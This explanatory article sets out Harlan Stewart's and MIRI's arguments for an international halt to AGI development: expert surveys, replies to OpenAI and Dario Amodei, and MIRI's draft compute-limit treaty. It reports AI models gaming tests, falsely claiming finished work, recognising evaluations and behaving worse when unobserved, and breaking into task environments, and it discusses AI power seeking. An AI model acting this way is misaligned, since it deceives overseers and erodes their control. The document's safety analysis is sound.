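# Harlan Stewart's arguments for an international halt to AGI development

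## Who Harlan Stewart is and how MIRI came to call for a halt

Harlan Stewart is Head of Outreach at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley, California, that has warned for two decades about the dangers of very capable artificial intelligence. Stewart argues that nobody knows how to make superintelligent AI safe, and that governments should agree to stop its development until somebody does. MIRI takes the same position, but came to it late. Its founders set out in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as they could, and for most of the time since, its researchers looked for a technical way to make such AI safe. MIRI turned to governments in 2023, which is why Stewart joined.

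Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. *The Problem*, MIRI's introduction for newcomers, points out that the leading AI companies openly aim to build it. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, and a system can be extremely capable without being aligned. By a halt, Stewart and MIRI mean an internationally agreed and enforced stop to frontier AI development, lasting until it can be done safely. A pause is a weaker measure, a temporary stop to some AI development by one company, one country or many.

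### The survey of AI researchers

Stewart came across the subject by accident in late 2014, when he found James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, a popular book on AI as a threat to human survival, in a used bookstore. He told Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, in *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"* (2026) that he first wondered why no one was talking about this, and then thought more people should be. He holds a degree in applied mathematics from Texas State University, according to MIRI, and taught mathematics for a year before becoming a researcher at AI Impacts, a Berkeley group that studies how AI is likely to develop.

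There he worked on a survey that people on every side of the AI risk debate still cite. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the results, and Stewart is one of the five authors who contributed equally. The team ran the survey in October 2023, writing to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them answered. Katja Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) that the invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk, so that worried researchers would have no special reason to reply.

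The main question on extinction was how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The 1,321 people who received this version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) repeats these figures for comparison with a later audience. The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very large numbers. The team gave two other versions of the question to randomly chosen groups. The median was 10% for the version about humans losing control of advanced AI and 5% for the version limited to the next hundred years. Depending on the version, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

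Many researchers in the same survey saw a real chance of catastrophe but did not want AI progress to slow down. Of all respondents, 68% thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones. Grace and colleagues also asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Only 5% chose "much slower" and another 30% "somewhat slower", while 39% wanted progress to go faster. Grace and colleagues add that their respondents are experts in AI research, with no special skill in forecasting. They cite an earlier study in which people with strong forecasting records put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, against 3% among AI experts.

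Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, was invited to take the survey but declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them took the "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that asking in this way promotes the idea of an existential threat. Grace's best evidence in reply is that respondents who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. This is a good answer to the suspicion that worried people were overrepresented among respondents, but a weaker one to Dietterich, because people who have never considered a question may be the most easily led by its wording.

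An open question avoids that problem, and a team at University College London asked one in the summer of 2024. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 4,260 researchers, who could say in their own words what worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, followed by misuse and misinformation, and a further 4% named alignment and control. Asked about the overall balance, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or matched its risks.

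The two results conflict less than either camp suggests. A researcher can believe in a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. Even the most common worry got barely a tenth of the answers, so a low share for any single worry is weak evidence of how likely people think it is. O'Donovan and colleagues do show that extinction was not foremost in most researchers' minds in 2024. Grace thinks their method is weaker than hers and puts their response rate at 4%, against 15% for her own survey. They report 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire, and the answers they analysed come to about 4% of the invitations they sent.

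Later studies have mostly asked different questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk. The experts gave 18 of these risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 under business as usual. But a million deaths or $100 billion in losses could count as a catastrophe, which is far short of extinction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled AI researchers had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety, and points to this as one source of the disagreement.

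AI has advanced enormously since 2023, but the figures from that year remain the usual point of comparison. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), a November study that put the same question to 241 AI models, still uses them to represent human researchers. Some individuals now give far higher numbers. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several from this autumn. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50% without giving a timeframe. These people chose to speak up, so their estimates don't show how opinion has changed across the profession as a whole.

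### From alignment research to "shut it all down"

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. They assumed that a mind more intelligent than humans would also be more moral, so the sooner it arrived the better. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation took up the alignment problem. From 2013 its researchers concentrated on the mathematical theory of how idealised agents reason and decide, and in 2017 they added a programme closer to engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, wrote that the 2017 programme had largely failed. MIRI spent the next two years regrouping.

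The public conversation changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. That month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

Yudkowsky did not sign the letter. He explained why in a 2023 TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He said he respected the signatories and granted that a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He believed that building superhuman AI under anything like present conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. He argued that nobody can calculate in advance where the critical thresholds lie, so a lab might cross one without noticing. He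 guessed that solving the safety problem could take thirty years or more. He also argued that engineers could not learn from their failures as they usually do, because the first serious failure would kill everyone.

Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, with no exception for governments or militaries. States would shut down the big computing clusters, track sales of the specialised chips and cap the computing power anyone may use for training, lowering the cap as methods improve. He also wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear retaliation. Many readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes, which he denied in a note added a few days later. He did not expect governments to adopt any of these measures.

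The article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and led to questions at a White House press briefing, as Stewart later reported in MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024). The reaction mattered to MIRI because it undercut its leaders' long-held view that a technical solution was more promising than politics, given the obvious obstacles to a worldwide agreement. By the end of 2023, their hope in a technical solution had fallen further, and outsiders, including senators, were taking the danger more seriously than MIRI's leaders had expected.

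Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, announced the change in a January 2024 strategy update with three objectives. The first was policy: to raise the chance that the major governments agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understand such systems far better and can keep them out of the hands of malicious or careless actors. The second was communications, to spread MIRI's picture of the situation widely enough to support the first. The third was research, which would continue, but with less hope of success unless policy gave it more time. Bourgon thought the policy effort was very unlikely to succeed, but that every other plan he knew of was even less likely to. One colleague attached a dissent to the update, arguing that MIRI was better at research and should use more of it to support safety standards.

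### Why MIRI does not ask for a compromise

Later in 2024, Gretta Duleba, then MIRI's communications manager, wrote more bluntly in a paper on its communications strategy that the aim was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide before it was too late.

Friends had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic, stay within the range of respectable opinion and save up credibility. She declined, mainly because of how laws get made. Politicians build coalitions by trading concessions, and she expected this to leave most bills meant to keep humanity alive too weak to do so. She thought legislators would pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they believed that misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone, including their own children, and that a softened message could not convince them of this. She also thought that plenty of other organisations were already taking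 the pragmatic route, many of them with staff who privately agreed with MIRI, and that audiences can tell when someone is trying to manage them. She accepted that MIRI might lose some invitations in the short run.

Duleba wrote that MIRI did not expect to convince a supermajority of recognised AI experts, whose profession Stewart had surveyed, and did not think its plan required it. Her main audience was policymakers and their advisers, especially those with a background in national security, followed by the general public.

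MIRI also makes one smaller request. It asks governments and labs to build what it calls an off switch, the technical and legal means of stopping dangerous AI development worldwide, so that they could act quickly if they later decided to. Building the switch would not itself halt anything. MIRI is willing to accept partial steps, and Yudkowsky preferred a six-month pause to none, but it refuses to present them as enough. It also does not want the halt to be permanent. Duleba wrote that never building smarter-than-human systems would be a tragedy.

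MIRI's whole approach depends on its estimate of the danger. One reader who replied to Duleba put the chance of human extinction from AI this century below 20%, and complained that MIRI argues by analogy and makes few predictions that anyone could check before the disaster itself. He therefore considered a shutdown premature. If he is right about the risk, modest laws that pass could do much more good than a worldwide halt that doesn't, and an organisation that tells legislators such laws cannot save them may make those laws harder to pass. If Duleba is right, the modest laws would achieve very little. This disagreement is about alignment, so changing the tone of MIRI's message cannot settle it.

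### Stewart at MIRI

Stewart joined MIRI in 2024. He told Shapira that he had always thought communications were important and that the announcement of the new strategy excited him. One of his first jobs was to revive the MIRI newsletter, which had not been published since July 2022. He wrote the issues that told subscribers about the new strategy that year, and he publicly corrected his mistakes, such as mistaking an old interview with Yudkowsky for a recent one.

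MIRI's output has grown a good deal since then. Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in 2025, and MIRI's governance researchers drafted a sample treaty late that year. In June 2026, *Announcing: AI StopWatch* introduced MIRI's daily news and commentary channel, which covers jobs, privacy and other everyday matters as well as extinction. MIRI hopes that readers who come for the everyday topics will stay for the coverage of extinction. This autumn, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and more than a thousand people in the industry called for a possible slowdown, MIRI published a new statement on the extinction threat, written by Aaron Scher and endorsed by Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky.

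Stewart's own views appear in an essay he signed in March 2025, in his posts on X and, at greatest length, in his February 2026 interview with Shapira. He gave that interview on his own behalf, not MIRI's, and when Shapira pressed him for a single number for the chance of catastrophe, he said 75%. The material above is not a reliable guide to his views. Two of his colleagues, Alana Horowitz Friedman and Rob Bensinger, signed the StopWatch announcement, and Scher's statement speaks for the institution.

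## Why Stewart says alignment is not on track

Stewart gave Shapira two other figures before he settled on 75%. He put the overall chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone at between 60% and 90%, and said he chose a range to show that it was a belief rather than a measurement. He thought the chance of disaster would probably be over 90% if a superintelligence were built tomorrow with current methods. Most of his optimism comes from the hope that nobody will build one that way. The 75% was for a slightly broader outcome, a future worth less than the past.

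Much of his pessimism is therefore about what people will do. If the risk is 90% when companies go ahead with current methods and zero when they don't, an overall risk of 75% means there is about an 83% chance that they go ahead.

Few prominent people in the field give estimates as high. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at 10% to 25% for a catastrophic outcome, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, at 10% to 20%. Hinton told CNN that anybody who offers such numbers is "really just making a wild guess". Stewart's case for waiting requires only what he calls a decent chance of extinction, so it would still hold at Amodei's figure. He also thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are much further from safety than they suggest, and he has answered both companies in detail.

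### OpenAI's case for learning by deployment

OpenAI set out its approach in *How we think about safety and alignment*, published early in 2025. The company used to picture AGI as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, developers can only practise for the moment by treating today's systems with more caution than their power seems to warrant, as OpenAI did when it initially withheld GPT-2, an early language model. It now expects a series of systems, each more useful than the last, and concludes that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. It therefore releases models step by step, which it calls iterative deployment, so that real use exposes hazards that laboratory tests miss and society has time to adapt. OpenAI also layers its safeguards, so that an accident would require all of them to fail, and it warns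 against assuming that today's training methods will align future systems by default.

Stewart replied that March in MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, one of a series in which authors speak only for themselves. He first addresses OpenAI's use of the word "continuous" for its new view. Forecasters call AI progress continuous when new results follow the trend in past data. That makes progress predictable, which is little comfort if the prediction is alarming. If OpenAI instead means slow and gradual, Stewart calls that doublespeak, because it contradicts OpenAI's own forecast that AGI will start to transform the world within a few years and leave it more different from today's than today's is from the 1500s.

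Stewart's charge of contradiction is too strong, because OpenAI is describing the size of the step from one system to the next, and small steps can come quickly. But OpenAI's argument also depends on the lessons from one system holding for the next, and Stewart has better evidence against that. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that its alignment techniques depend on human supervision, that people won't be able to supervise systems much smarter than they are, and that the techniques therefore won't scale to superintelligence. Capabilities could rise smoothly and still pass the point where supervision stops working. Stewart complains that in 2025 OpenAI left this out while presenting a 2022 result as an example of a method that scales. In that result, AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in AI-written summaries.

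Stewart also objects to how OpenAI responds to uncertainty. OpenAI believes that theory can't reveal every alignment problem in advance, so developers should take small steps and measure as they go. Stewart argues that if superintelligence might well kill everyone, people who don't know whether it will should wait. He thinks the last 50,000 years already provide relevant evidence, since more intelligent minds have had a powerful advantage over less intelligent ones throughout that time. In his view, scientists have no duty to run an experiment that is likely to kill them. He goes too far when he takes OpenAI to imply that only building frontier models can produce meaningful evidence. OpenAI wrote that it learns from deployment "rather than just theoretical principles", and it also describes laboratory work. But it does not say how much uncertainty would make it stop.

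Stewart had already looked at how other scientists handled this kind of choice in *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, which he wrote for AI Impacts in December 2023. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, reportedly would have given up on the atomic bomb if the chance of destroying the Earth were above about three in a million. In 1999, physicists writing for CERN called a new American collider safe because they put the chance of a planet-destroying accident at no more than two in a hundred million. Another physicist, Adrian Kent, answered that even this amounted to 120 expected deaths, and proposed a limit of one in a quadrillion per year. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he might accept a risk from AI of up to 2% if humanity learned the answers to all its greatest questions. All these limits are below AI researchers' median estimates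 of 5% to 10%, most by many orders of magnitude.

The comparison makes Stewart's case look a little stronger than it is. The collider figure is an upper bound that physicists derived from observations of supernovae, while the AI figures are the opinions of people who, as Stewart himself says, have no agreed way to calculate the risk.

The biologists of the 1970s are a closer parallel, because they couldn't calculate their risk either. They feared that recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, might produce deadly new pathogens. In 1974 a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg asked for a moratorium on some experiments, and biologists kept to it even though they disagreed about the danger. A conference the next year let most of the work resume under strict guidelines. Berg later said that they had overestimated the risks but had been sensible to be cautious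 without data. So scientists have stopped work under uncertainty before, but they stopped only some experiments, and for about a year. Stewart wants to stop an entire industry until somebody solves a problem that may take decades.

Stewart's last complaint is that OpenAI hasn't met the burden of proof. OpenAI believes that greater intelligence can help to align superintelligence, but admits that this is "not yet proven". Stewart thinks that a company that says it is creating something far more intelligent than humanity, doesn't know how to control it and considers extinction possible must show that it won't kill everyone. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, made a similar criticism of the same document. According to Fortune (2025), he thought it made the company more inclined to release models unless somebody had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

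OpenAI did not write that, and it acknowledged that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise. But its default is still to continue, which in practice leaves critics to make the case for stopping. Stewart's standard is also hard to meet, because showing that a superintelligence is safe requires better science, and some of that science may require more capable models than exist today.

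### The two thresholds

Stewart's central argument is that OpenAI's alignment plan rests on an unproven belief. OpenAI plans to build an AI that is good enough at research to work out how to align superintelligence. This is safe only if AI becomes able to solve alignment before it becomes able to cause a global catastrophe. Stewart writes in his reply that nobody knows where these two thresholds are, how far apart they are, or even whether they are meaningfully different.

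Suppose capability runs along a single scale and companies climb it ten points at a time, from 60 to 70 to 80. If AI can solve alignment at 70 and cause a catastrophe at 90, a company can build a system at 70, have it solve alignment, wait while people check the answer, and apply the solution to everything it builds afterwards. If the numbers are reversed, the company has a system that could cause a catastrophe two steps before it has one that could prevent it. If AI can solve alignment at 72 and cause a catastrophe at 78, the step from 70 to 80 passes both thresholds at once. Smaller steps would let the company solve alignment first in this last case, which is a point in favour of OpenAI's gradual approach, but they can't help if AI can cause a catastrophe before it can solve alignment.

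Even if the gap is wide, the company has to recognise that it is in the gap and stay there while its rivals continue to advance. The AI also has to try to solve the alignment problem. Stewart points out that nobody knows how to make an AI reliably try to do this, which is the same problem at an earlier stage.

Stewart's argument is weakest where it treats the thresholds as fixed. The damage a system can do depends partly on what it has access to, so containment and monitoring can raise the level of capability at which a catastrophe becomes possible. Stewart expects a superintelligence to get around nearly any security that people design. He quotes Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, who doubted in 2015 that such measures would work against anything except accidental errors. It is much less clear that a system only slightly better than people at research could get around them. One system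 also doesn't have to solve the whole alignment problem, because each generation might align a slightly stronger successor. These points don't show that the thresholds come in the right order, but they do mean that developers have some influence over the order, which Stewart doesn't discuss.

### Can AI do alignment research?

Anthropic began to test this in 2026. In an experiment it published in April, it asked copies of its model Claude to work out how to train a strong model with only a weaker one as its teacher. The problem stands in for people supervising an AI smarter than they are. A score of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it reaches its full ability. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. But The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the results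 vanished in production.

The companies have stronger evidence from August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), Claude agents looked for training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception, flattery of users and power seeking. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and the agents were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight safety researchers, with up to eight hours each, proposed ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas,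 while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

In a part of the study that bears directly on the two thresholds, Chen and colleagues had one Claude model improve an early version of a slightly more capable one, which had received some alignment training but not most of it. In about 60 hours the weaker model brought the stronger one to 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. So a weaker model can do much of the work of aligning a stronger one, at least when the gap is small and people know how to measure the failures. Stewart worries about failures that people can't measure. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to research that is hard to check, and they did not test whether the gains last through extensive further training. They also caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting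 the same model to get a higher score by chance.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute, is about the research that is hard to check. It argues, without running an experiment, that AIs doing this research could persuade people that a dangerous system is safe even if the AIs are not plotting anything. Somebody has to judge what tests on today's models imply about future ones, and then combine many results that may share the same flaw. Developers train AI to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be those people are least likely to notice. Most sciences find such mistakes later, when something fails, but here the failure could be the release of a misaligned system. Current models already misreport their work. When developers set impossible coding tasks, one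 Claude model tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of cases.

This adds a condition that Stewart did not spell out. Even if AI solves alignment before it becomes dangerous, people must be able to tell the real solution from a convincing false one. Geoffrey Irving, one of the four authors, told Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours podcast in June that the companies' plans might work, but that there isn't compelling evidence they will keep working once AI surpasses human level. Irving's view supports Stewart's complaint about unproven assumptions better than it supports a figure above 90%.

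### Amodei and instrumental convergence

Stewart's interview with Shapira was about *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay Amodei published in January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei warns that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could be one or two years away and would have a fairly good shot at taking over the world if it chose to. He and Stewart disagree about how likely such AI is to make that choice.

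Stewart relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that the same means, such as self-preservation, resources and power, serve most goals. An AI trying to cure a disease and an AI trying to win a lawsuit would both do better with more money, and neither could succeed if somebody switched it off. This lets Stewart make predictions about a future system without knowing its goals. In the version that Amodei criticises, a model trained on many kinds of task learns that power helps with all of them and applies this in the real world.

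Amodei calls this a vague argument about incentives that people mistake for "definitive proof". After more than a decade of building AI, he thinks outsiders badly underestimate how often neat theories turn out wrong, especially theories about how training generalises. He says this argument assumes a system that pursues a single narrow goal by whatever means work best. Anthropic's researchers have found that models instead pick up a vast range of humanlike motives, or personas, from the human writing they learn from, and that later training mostly selects among these. Training can also teach a model how to do its work, so that it doesn't have to derive its methods from the goal alone.

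Stewart doesn't claim to have proof, and he thinks it is a strange standard to set. Amodei defines "doomerism" partly as the belief that doom is inevitable, and Stewart told Shapira that if he believed that, he would just be relaxing. He wants to argue about whether the risk is high enough to justify a pause, which Amodei rejects in his essay as untenable. He adds that every forecast about systems nobody has built yet, including Amodei's, needs some theory to connect it with what people have observed. The lack of proof is therefore not a good objection to his position. A better one is that predictions from first principles have a poor record, which makes a figure above 90% hard to support with that kind of argument.

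Stewart replies that a system with three aims has the goal of getting some of each, and that power helps with that too. He also expects capable systems to choose actions by their outcomes, because doing so is much of what makes them capable and lets them beat systems that don't. Companies want AI that can make scientific discoveries and do any job, which it can't do by repeating steps from its training. He compares this to a war, in which a general who has won battles will beat an actor who has played generals in films.

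This is a convincing argument that capable systems will be good at finding effective plans, but it doesn't show which plans they will carry out. A system could recognize that power would be useful and still not seek it, as many people do, if training had given it limits on its methods. Stewart's point about combining goals doesn't settle this, since one of the goals could be to leave people in charge. Amodei is right that a system won't necessarily take power just because it would help. But he doesn't claim that anyone can reliably train such limits into a model. He calls training more art than science, and describes intelligence, agency, coherence and poor controllability together as "a recipe for existential danger".

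Some experimental evidence favours Amodei's messier picture. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's error into bias and variance (error = bias² + variance). On a multiple-choice question, a model shows bias if it keeps choosing the same wrong answer and variance if its answer changes each time. Consistent pursuit of a wrong goal would appear as bias, while failures from variance would look more like industrial accidents. In an artificial test environment, variance became the larger part of the error as models grew. This is evidence against the simplest picture, in which a system applies all its intelligence to one wrong goal. It is less reassuring about superintelligence, because Amodei himself observes that models become more coherent over long periods as they take on longer tasks.

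Stewart's argument about personas is stronger. He says Anthropic can observe how Claude behaves but has no real insight into what drives the behaviour, and that the motives behind a charming personality could be quite alien. People already talk models out of their personas. Amodei gives better evidence for Stewart's argument than Stewart does. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's safety tests as tests, and when researchers altered a model's internal state to make it believe it wasn't being evaluated, it behaved worse.

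In another experiment, Anthropic trained Claude in an environment where it could cheat, but told it not to. Claude cheated, concluded that it must be a bad person, and behaved destructively in other ways. The problem went away when Anthropic told Claude that cheating was welcome. This supports Amodei's view that personas shape behaviour, but good behaviour that depends on the wording of an instruction is weak evidence about what a far more capable model would do. Anthropic's best answer is interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, which could in principle reveal motives that don't show in its behaviour.

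### What evidence would make a company stop

Amodei says he would support much stronger measures if there were "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger". Stewart asks what that evidence would be. AI agents already get around obstacles in ways that nobody intended, for example by breaking into the software environment of a coding task, and he doesn't know whether this counts. He wants companies to say in advance what would make them stop. Otherwise, he argues, people who would have to give up enormous wealth can always persuade themselves that the time to stop hasn't come.

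This demand is reasonable whether the risk is 10% or 90%. OpenAI has criteria for releasing a model but does not say what would make it stop building more capable ones. If the risks became unacceptable even relative to the benefits, it says it would work hard on reducing them and test the model in controlled settings. Amodei objects to fixed criteria because, he writes, Anthropic has found with its own voluntary rules that lines which seem important beforehand often turn out to be silly. That is a poor reason to name no criteria, though it is a good reason to revise them as people learn more, preferably with outsiders involved.

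Stewart compares AI companies' appeals to uncertainty with those of the tobacco industry. In his reply to OpenAI, he quotes a 1954 advertisement in which cigarette makers said many scientists questioned the statistics on smoking and lung cancer, and a 1997 advertisement in which Mobil promised better answers about global warming within a decade. He told Shapira that tobacco companies knew more about the danger than they admitted, as their internal documents later showed. He described deliberate deception as only the most cynical reading of Amodei and thought unconscious bias was also possible.

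The tobacco comparison fits the AI companies' incentives, but it doesn't support a charge of deceit. AI companies also profit from carrying on while the question stays open, and other people would bear most of the harm. But the tobacco companies played down a danger that their own research supported, whereas Amodei has published a long essay about the danger of his product. Stewart produces no internal document showing that Amodei privately believes something worse, and the statements he accuses OpenAI of leaving out were public. Independent researchers also disagree widely about AI risk, so the companies did not invent the uncertainty. Another difference helps Stewart's case. Doctors could count the deaths from smoking while the industry stalled, but equivalent evidence about superintelligence might come only from a catastrophe.

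## Whether an international halt could work

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI development "fundamentally untenable". One reason is that powerful AI is so simple to create. He writes that it almost emerges "spontaneously from the right combination of data and raw computation", so if one company declines to build it, others will do so nearly as fast. The other reason is that authoritarian countries would carry on even if every company in the democracies stopped. Given AI's economic and military value and "the lack of any meaningful enforcement mechanism", he doesn't see how anyone could convince them to stop.

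Stewart told Shapira that the phrase "raw computation" obscures the weak point in Amodei's argument. Training a powerful model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which are extremely hard to make and which governments can regulate. He said Amodei would be right if the main ingredient were something as common as water.

Amodei's alternative supports Stewart on this point. He wants democracies to deny autocracies chips and chip-making equipment, which would slow them down for a few years and give the democracies time to build AI more carefully. He says in a footnote that export controls on chips "appear to mostly just work". But export controls require only the countries that make the chips to agree, while a halt also requires rivals to agree and to let inspectors in. Amodei adds that American policymakers have largely rejected even his modest proposals because there is so much money in AI,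 which is a better argument against a halt than the simplicity of the recipe for AI.

Stewart also thinks that calling coordination impossible helps make it so, because people who expect everyone else to race will race too. He is right if each government would rather stop as long as the other did, since trust then matters a great deal and Amodei's pessimism does harm. But governments that would rather win than see both stop will race whatever anybody says. A government that shared Stewart's view of the danger would want a mutual stop, while one that put the risk at 10% might accept that risk for the chance to win.

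Stewart said that a treaty "very well might fail", but that it takes little optimism to think it worth trying. He wished Amodei had at least said that a pause would be good if somebody could make it work. He understood Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, to have said roughly that at Davos. Amodei has since taken steps to slow his own company. Above all, Stewart wants critics to argue about the details of a treaty that his colleagues have drafted, instead of debating whether a pause is possible in the abstract.

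### The draft treaty

In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft agreement of fifteen articles with notes on the reasons and precedents for each. Scher and colleagues describe the numbers in the draft as best guesses.

The United States and China would lead the halt. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, somebody else would catch up within a couple of years. The two countries would form an Executive Council that acts by consensus, and could add other members later. A technical body would coordinate the monitoring and adjust the limits, subject to a veto by either country.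 Other countries would join partly because only members could buy AI chips. Taiwan, which makes most of those chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

The treaty would limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training them. Developers would have to report any run above 10²² operations in advance and get approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Nobody could use more than 10²⁴ operations to train a new model, or more than 10²³ to train an existing one further. These limits go well beyond freezing training runs at their current size. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times the limit for new models. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the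 draft, about 30 models had used more than 10²⁵ operations by 2025. People could keep using existing models, and the technical body could make exceptions for things like medical software and self-driving cars.

Anyone with computing power equal to more than sixteen H100s, a type of Nvidia chip designed for AI, would have to keep it in a registered facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Governments would have 120 days to find and register every cluster above the limit. Owners would keep their chips, but inspectors would monitor their use with cameras and power readings, and by rerunning computing jobs that owners had declared. Inspectors could also limit the speed of the connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. If inspectors still couldn't tell what a facility was doing,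 its chips would have to be switched off.

Monitoring of new chips would start at the factory, which is feasible because few companies are involved. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines TSMC needs to produce the most advanced chips.

Members would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, along with research on better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations.

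A member accused of breaking the rules would have five days to explain itself. If the explanation didn't settle the matter, the Council could order more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage, seize or bomb a facility to prevent superintelligence, much as Yudkowsky had proposed in TIME, and the others would promise not to retaliate.

### Banning something that does not exist

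Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a course on the effects of AI at Stanford, thinks this kind of treaty has no clear target. His Persuasion article *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* is a reply to Andrea Miotti's call for a ban in the same magazine, but his argument also applies to MIRI's draft. He says no test distinguishes a superintelligent system from today's systems, or research that leads to one from research that doesn't. He concludes that an effective ban would have to stop all related research and take the most advanced models off the market. He adds that satellites can't tell an AI data centre from one that streams films or processes shopping orders.

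Under the draft treaty, inspectors would count computing operations, so they wouldn't need to recognise superintelligence. They would also work inside the data centres, where AI chips are easy to identify by their large, fast memory and specialised circuits. Scher and colleagues cite the protocol on blinding laser weapons as a precedent. They acknowledge that it bans using and transferring the weapons but not testing them, so it is only a partial precedent for a treaty that must stop anyone from building superintelligence.

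Kaplan's point about research is harder to answer. Officials would have to decide which work brings superintelligence closer, though the draft lets them change the categories as the field changes. They would probably get some of these decisions wrong. A ban that is too narrow could miss a crucial step toward superintelligence, and one that is too broad could stop useful work.

### Hidden chips and better algorithms

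Nobody would have to register a cluster of 16 or fewer H100s. Scher and colleagues assume that each chip runs at half its peak speed in a low-precision number format, performing about 990 trillion operations per second. Sixteen chips would then perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so a training run of 10²⁴ operations would take about 63 million seconds, or two years. The table extends the calculation to other training runs and to a cluster of 1,000 chips.

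| Operations | Significance | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Reporting and approval begin | 7 days | 3 hours |
| 10²³ | Limit for further training of existing models | 73 days | 28 hours |
| 10²⁴ | Limit for new models | 2 years | 12 days |
| 10²⁵ | Passed by about 30 models by 2025 | 20 years | 4 months |

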